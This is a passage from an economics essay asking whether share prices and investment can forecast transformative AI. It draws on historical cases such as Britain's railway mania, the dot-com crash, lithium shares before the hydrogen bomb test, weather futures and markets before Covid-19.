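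US data for 2025 look a little like this. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that investment in information technology grew strongly in the first three quarters and made up for declines in housing and other buildings. But high interest rates would have the same effect on construction. If companies were avoiding long commitments because of AI, they should have cut spending on buildings much more than on machines and vehicles, which pay for themselves sooner. Instead, investment in equipment outside AI was also weak. Qoshe's *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (2026) quotes a Pantheon analyst calling the decline "worryingly broad-based". That looks more like an ordinary slowdown in the rest of the economy than preparation for transformative AI.

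## How well have markets foreseen earlier technologies?

The weight given to AI share prices and spending should depend partly on how well investors judged earlier technologies. They have often been right that a technology would matter but wrong about who would profit from it, or when.

### Britain's railways in the 1840s

British railway shares doubled in value between 1843 and 1845 and then collapsed, according to *Railway Mania* (2011). By 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calls this the greatest technology mania in history by many measures. Odlyzko estimates that the total spent on construction, land and legal fees was equivalent, as a share of the economy, to $4–5 trillion for the United States around 2010, or roughly 30% of a year's GDP. By comparison, the five largest AI spenders' capital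 expenditure from 2024 to 2026 comes to about 4.5%.

British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would spread. Britain had about 2,000 miles of track in 1843 and more than 6,000 by 1850, and the lines stayed in use for generations. But profits were lower than investors had expected. If a country has spent £60 million on railways that earn £3 million a year, its return is 5%. If it then spends another £180 million, profits have to reach £12 million a year to keep that return, so traffic has to grow about fourfold. Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing that demand would fall short, and that the Railway Mania is therefore convincing evidence against market efficiency.

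The economist Gareth Campbell disagrees. *Railway Mania* summarises his argument that share prices were rational given past, current and future dividends. But he calls this rationality "myopic", because investors did not look far enough ahead. The dispute matters more for theories of how markets work than for forecasting from prices, because on either account an observer in 1845 could not have learned from railway shares what railways would earn in the 1850s.

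Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* found very few inexperienced investors in the records, so they probably weren't to blame for the mania. Railway insiders also invested substantial amounts of their own money, and did no better than other experienced investors. They knew how to build and run a railway, but evidently that didn't help them predict how much money the next one would make. AI executives who invest heavily in their own companies could have the same problem.

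Investors in the 1840s also had an encouraging precedent. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but made money for investors. The capital invested was comparable, as a share of GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010. Someone who knew only that people were investing huge sums in railways could not have told the profitable boom of the 1830s from the ruinous one of the 1840s.

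A common defence of the second boom is that investors lost money but the country got its railways. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this to Odlyzko and to the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner, who were less positive. Even if the defence is right, it separates the usefulness of railways from the return on railway shares, and a share price bears directly only on the return.

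### The internet and telecoms boom

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. An index of mostly older companies rose and fell much less.

Telecoms companies also invested heavily in the internet's physical network, spending about $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic cables in the United States, by Odlyzko's estimate. One reason was a badly mistaken estimate of demand. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold each year. According to public estimates from the late 1990s, it was roughly doubling each year. Over five years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 32, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by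 more than 300,000.

Fast-growing demand can eventually catch up with excess capacity. If a company has 16 times the fibre capacity it needs and demand doubles every year, its cables will be full in four years. But the company has to pay interest in the meantime, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Much of the fibre lay unused for years before later owners, who had often bought it cheaply, found customers for it.

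Investors in 1999 correctly expected the internet to become central to the economy, but they expected the profits too soon and often from the wrong companies. Anyone who took the crash as evidence that the internet would matter little was also wrong. Pástor and Veronesi report that US multifactor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by about 1% a year in the three years to 2002 and 2.5% a year in the three years to 2005. Growth picked up just after share prices hit bottom, although the internet wasn't necessarily the only cause.

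### Can a boom and bust be rational?

Pástor and Veronesi argue that share prices can rise and fall in this way even if investors make no mistakes. In their model, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity, and investors learn by watching a few small companies use it. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it.

Suppose a company using the technology will make a single payment to shareholders in ten years. Investors at first expect $50 and want a return of 5% a year, so the share costs $31. Good results raise the expected payment to $100 and the price to $61. Further good news raises the payment to $130, but also makes it very likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. The share is now riskier to hold, because if the technology disappoints, shareholders will lose money just when everyone else is getting poorer. If they want 12% a year to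 accept that risk, the price falls to

130 / 1.12^10 = $42.

Good news causes the fall, which investors could not have predicted. When the share cost $61, they didn't know whether the next results would be good or bad. The pattern looks predictable afterwards because people study technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi mention airships as a technology that survived only on a small scale, and economists writing about technological revolutions rarely discuss airship shares.

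Some of the evidence fits. In 1997, Nasdaq shares tended to move by 1% when older companies' shares moved by 1%. By mid-2002 they tended to move by 2%, so technology companies' fortunes had become more closely tied to everyone else's. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar change in American railway shares in the 1850s, when the network grew from about 9,000 miles to over 30,000 and the first railway bridge across the Mississippi, built in 1856, allowed it to expand west. Yet railway shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, compared with 34% for other shares. The railway data are weaker evidence than the Nasdaq data because they cover few companies and leave out dividends, and there was also a banking panic in 1857.

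Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, re-ran the model and found that the fall in prices depended on a simplifying assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change adoption from unlikely to almost certain, and the risk to shareholders jumps. If the economy can adopt the technology at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected date only slightly closer. Risk then rises gradually, and with the model's original settings, share prices keep rising until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had also solved this more realistic version, but they reported the ratio of prices to the companies' book value, which does fall, rather than the prices themselves.

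The theory also has trouble explaining the dot-com crash. If rising risk caused the crash, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. Gutierrez and Ready found that both the forecast and actual profitability of expensive Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their share prices. A simpler explanation is that investors had expected too much profit, and prices fell when they realized this.

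Britain's railway mania doesn't seem to fit either. In *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, Campbell and Turner built a daily index of share prices for 1843–50 and found little evidence that the growing likelihood of large-scale adoption explained the boom and bust.

If Pástor and Veronesi's theory is right, a crash in AI shares could mean that the whole economy was about to adopt AI. Gutierrez and Ready make that reading much less plausible, so a crash would more likely mean that investors expected lower profits. However, Pástor and Veronesi's warning about studying only successful technologies doesn't depend on their theory of risk.

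### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

The best-known story of a market revealing a technical secret comes from the economist Armen Alchian. In the early 1950s he worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, and wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used. Colleagues who knew would not tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and followed their share prices. He later recalled that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. He circulated a memo in January, and RAND told him to withdraw it two days later. The bomb did contain lithium, and the United States tested it on 1 March 1954.

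RAND destroyed the memo, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspapers. The prices don't match Alchian's memory.

| Date | Lithium Corporation's share price | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that the bomb might use lithium |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 | The company had reported much higher earnings on 30 November |
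| 26 February 1954 | $8.88 | The *Wall Street Journal* had called lithium the key to a new hydrogen bomb on 28 January |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 | Newspapers had been reporting since 14 March that the test was of a hydrogen bomb |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | The *Journal* again reported that hydrogen bombs used lithium |

The share price reached $13 only in March, three weeks after the test and almost two months after a national newspaper had named the metal. But Lithium Corporation's shares had already gained 73% in January and February, before the test. Newhard thinks insiders may have been trading on what they knew, which was largely legal at the time. Over all of 1954 the company's shares gained 461%, while shares in the three companies representing the other metals gained between 61% and 64%.

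Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the period that Alchian said he had studied. The shares rose by a little over 20% between August and December 1953. The rise was statistically significant when Struby estimated normal returns using data from January to July, but not at the usual 5% level when he stopped at the end of June. When he added data from 1954, the rise was mostly insignificant until the end of March. Traders who knew nothing about bombs could also have bought the shares because they had heard about the company's earnings. The November report showed earnings per share of 26 cents for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier.

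If the prices had carried no information, the best performer among four metals would still have been the right one a quarter of the time. Lithium's lead in 1954 was probably too large to be luck, but the story is weaker than Alchian's version suggests as evidence that markets can uncover a secret before the press does.

Newhard considers the price rise reasonable in hindsight because the United States went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. The company's sales doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956, but its profit fell by 42% in 1955. In its best year up to 1959, it earned about 87 cents a share, or 3% of the share price at the end of 1954. Investors may therefore have paid too much for the shares, even though they identified the right metal.

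### Weather futures and global warming

Weather futures provide better evidence that prices can follow science. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange offers futures contracts whose value depends on the temperature in a particular city over one month. The summer contracts are based on cooling degree days, which measure how far each day's average temperature is above 65°F. A day that averages 75°F adds ten to the month's total. Energy companies can use the contracts to protect themselves against unusual weather, and their prices show what temperatures traders expect.

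*Market expectations of a warming climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2021) compared the prices of weather futures with weather records and climate model projections for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020. Prices changed over the years at rates comparable to both the observed warming and the projections. In the places and months where the observed and projected trends differed, prices were closer to the projections, so traders were apparently doing more than extrapolating from recent weather.

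The one exception was February in the north-eastern United States, which traders priced as if it were getting colder. The older climate models didn't predict this, but fairly new research had found that warming could disturb the polar vortex, a mass of cold air around the Arctic, and send cold air south. Traders seem to have taken this research into account, which makes the overall result more convincing.

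But the contracts show only that traders accepted the warming trend as it happened. Schlenker and Taylor used prices from 10 to 30 days in advance, as BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out. A trader who expected warming to stop in 2030 would have priced a contract for July 2015 the same as one who expected it to speed up. The finding therefore doesn't show that a 30-year contract on temperature would be accurate.

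### Share prices before the pandemic

Covid-19 tested whether investors could anticipate a rare global event from public information, although it was not a technology. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 still closed at a record high on 19 February.

| Date in 2020 | Event | S&P 500 at the close |
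|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | 3,326 |
| 19 February | Record high | 3,386 |
| 28 February | End of the first week after Italy found large outbreaks | 2,954 |
| 23 March | Lowest close | 2,237 |

On one reading, investors failed badly. Scientists already knew that the virus spread between people and could kill, and Wuhan's lockdown showed how seriously the Chinese government took it. Someone who shorted the index on 23 January would have lost about 2% after four weeks but gained 33% after two months.

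The other reading is that investors reacted when the odds changed. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003, so they might have been able to contain this one. Suppose investors gave a pandemic a 10% chance in early February and expected it to lower share prices by 34%. The index should then have been only 3.4% lower than without the virus, and unrelated good news could easily have hidden that. If Italy's outbreaks raised the chance to 40%, prices should have dropped by another 10.6%. The S&P 500 actually fell by 11.5% that week. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a record high followed by a crash doesn't prove that investors had ignored the virus.

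Other prices had moved earlier. Chinese shares fell by almost 8% on 3 February, when the Shanghai exchange reopened after the New Year holiday, and the ten-year US government bond yield fell from about 1.9% at the start of the year to 1.6% by 19 February. The economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found in 2020 that American companies more exposed to trade with China did worse than others before the crash. So investors were thinking about the virus, but mostly as a problem for China and its trading partners.

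They reacted later than some scientists, but two to three weeks before the United States declared a national emergency. Share prices also don't forecast infections or deaths directly. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020, long before the pandemic ended, partly because governments and central banks had spent heavily to support the economy.

### What separates the successes from the failures

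The markets did best when investors learned quickly whether they were right and when the event obviously affected what they would be paid.

| Case | Wait for the outcome | Link from the event to investors' money | Precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather futures | Weeks | Written into the contract | Decades of temperature records | Followed the warming trend |
| Lithium shares | Months | Government orders from a few producers | Earlier demand for bomb materials | Favoured the right metal, perhaps at too high a price |
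| US shares before Covid-19 | Weeks | Depended on lockdowns and government support | SARS | Fell only after outbreaks outside Asia |
| Railway shares in the 1840s | Years | Depended on traffic and rival lines | A profitable boom in the 1830s | Right about the technology, wrong about profit |
| Internet and telecoms shares | Years | Depended on business models that few companies had tested | Mixed | Right about the technology, wrong about profit and timing |

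Weather futures have the strongest record and also let traders learn from repetition. Eight cities with one contract a month for 20 years would produce 1,920 outcomes. A trader who ignored warming would repeatedly lose a little money and eventually have to change her mind or stop trading. Railway investors had less chance to learn this way because they got only one outcome, years after they had paid for their shares.

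Past events are a useful guide only when the next event resembles them. Temperature records were a good guide to the next month's temperatures, but SARS led people to expect that Covid-19 would be easier to contain than it was, and the railway boom of the 1830s made the next railway boom look safer. Investors could compare transformative AI to the internet, electricity or the industrial revolution, and these comparisons would lead them to very different prices.

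Markets should be fairly good at forecasting next quarter's demand for AI chips, because investors get results every three months and chip sales lead directly to profits. Investors have no similar record for an event in the 2040s that could change how much profits are worth and who receives them.

Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since they tend to occur together. Weather futures, for example, have short waits, clear payments and good records, so we can't tell from them whether a market with only one of these would do as well.

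### Famous cases and missing ones

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, which makes them a poor sample. Alchian's study became famous because it correctly identified lithium. If a beryllium company's shares had risen most, RAND would have had no reason to suppress his memo and few people would have heard of it.

Choosing which technologies to study by how they turned out can also make accurate share prices look wrong. Suppose 20 new technologies each have a 5% chance of transforming the economy, and share prices reflect those chances exactly. On average, one will succeed. A historian who studies only that one will find that investors gave it a 5% chance and conclude that they missed it, although their prices were right. Studying only famous crashes leads to the opposite error, that investors are always too optimistic.

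*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found evidence of bubbles in about 73% of them. This is much better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, but the sample includes only innovations that we now know were major, so it can't show how often investors were excited about technologies that came to nothing. The study also tests whether prices rose and fell too far, not whether they could be used to predict when a technology would spread.

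There doesn't seem to be a systematic sample showing how well markets predicted the timing of earlier technologies. Researchers could build one by choosing dates in advance, say every tenth year since 1850, and listing the technologies that newspapers and investors were discussing on each date. They would then compare what share prices implied with what had happened 10, 20 and 30 years later, including for the technologies that failed. The hardest part would be interpreting the prices, as it is for AI today, because a high share price in 1900 could have reflected expectations of either a large profit soon or a larger one much later.
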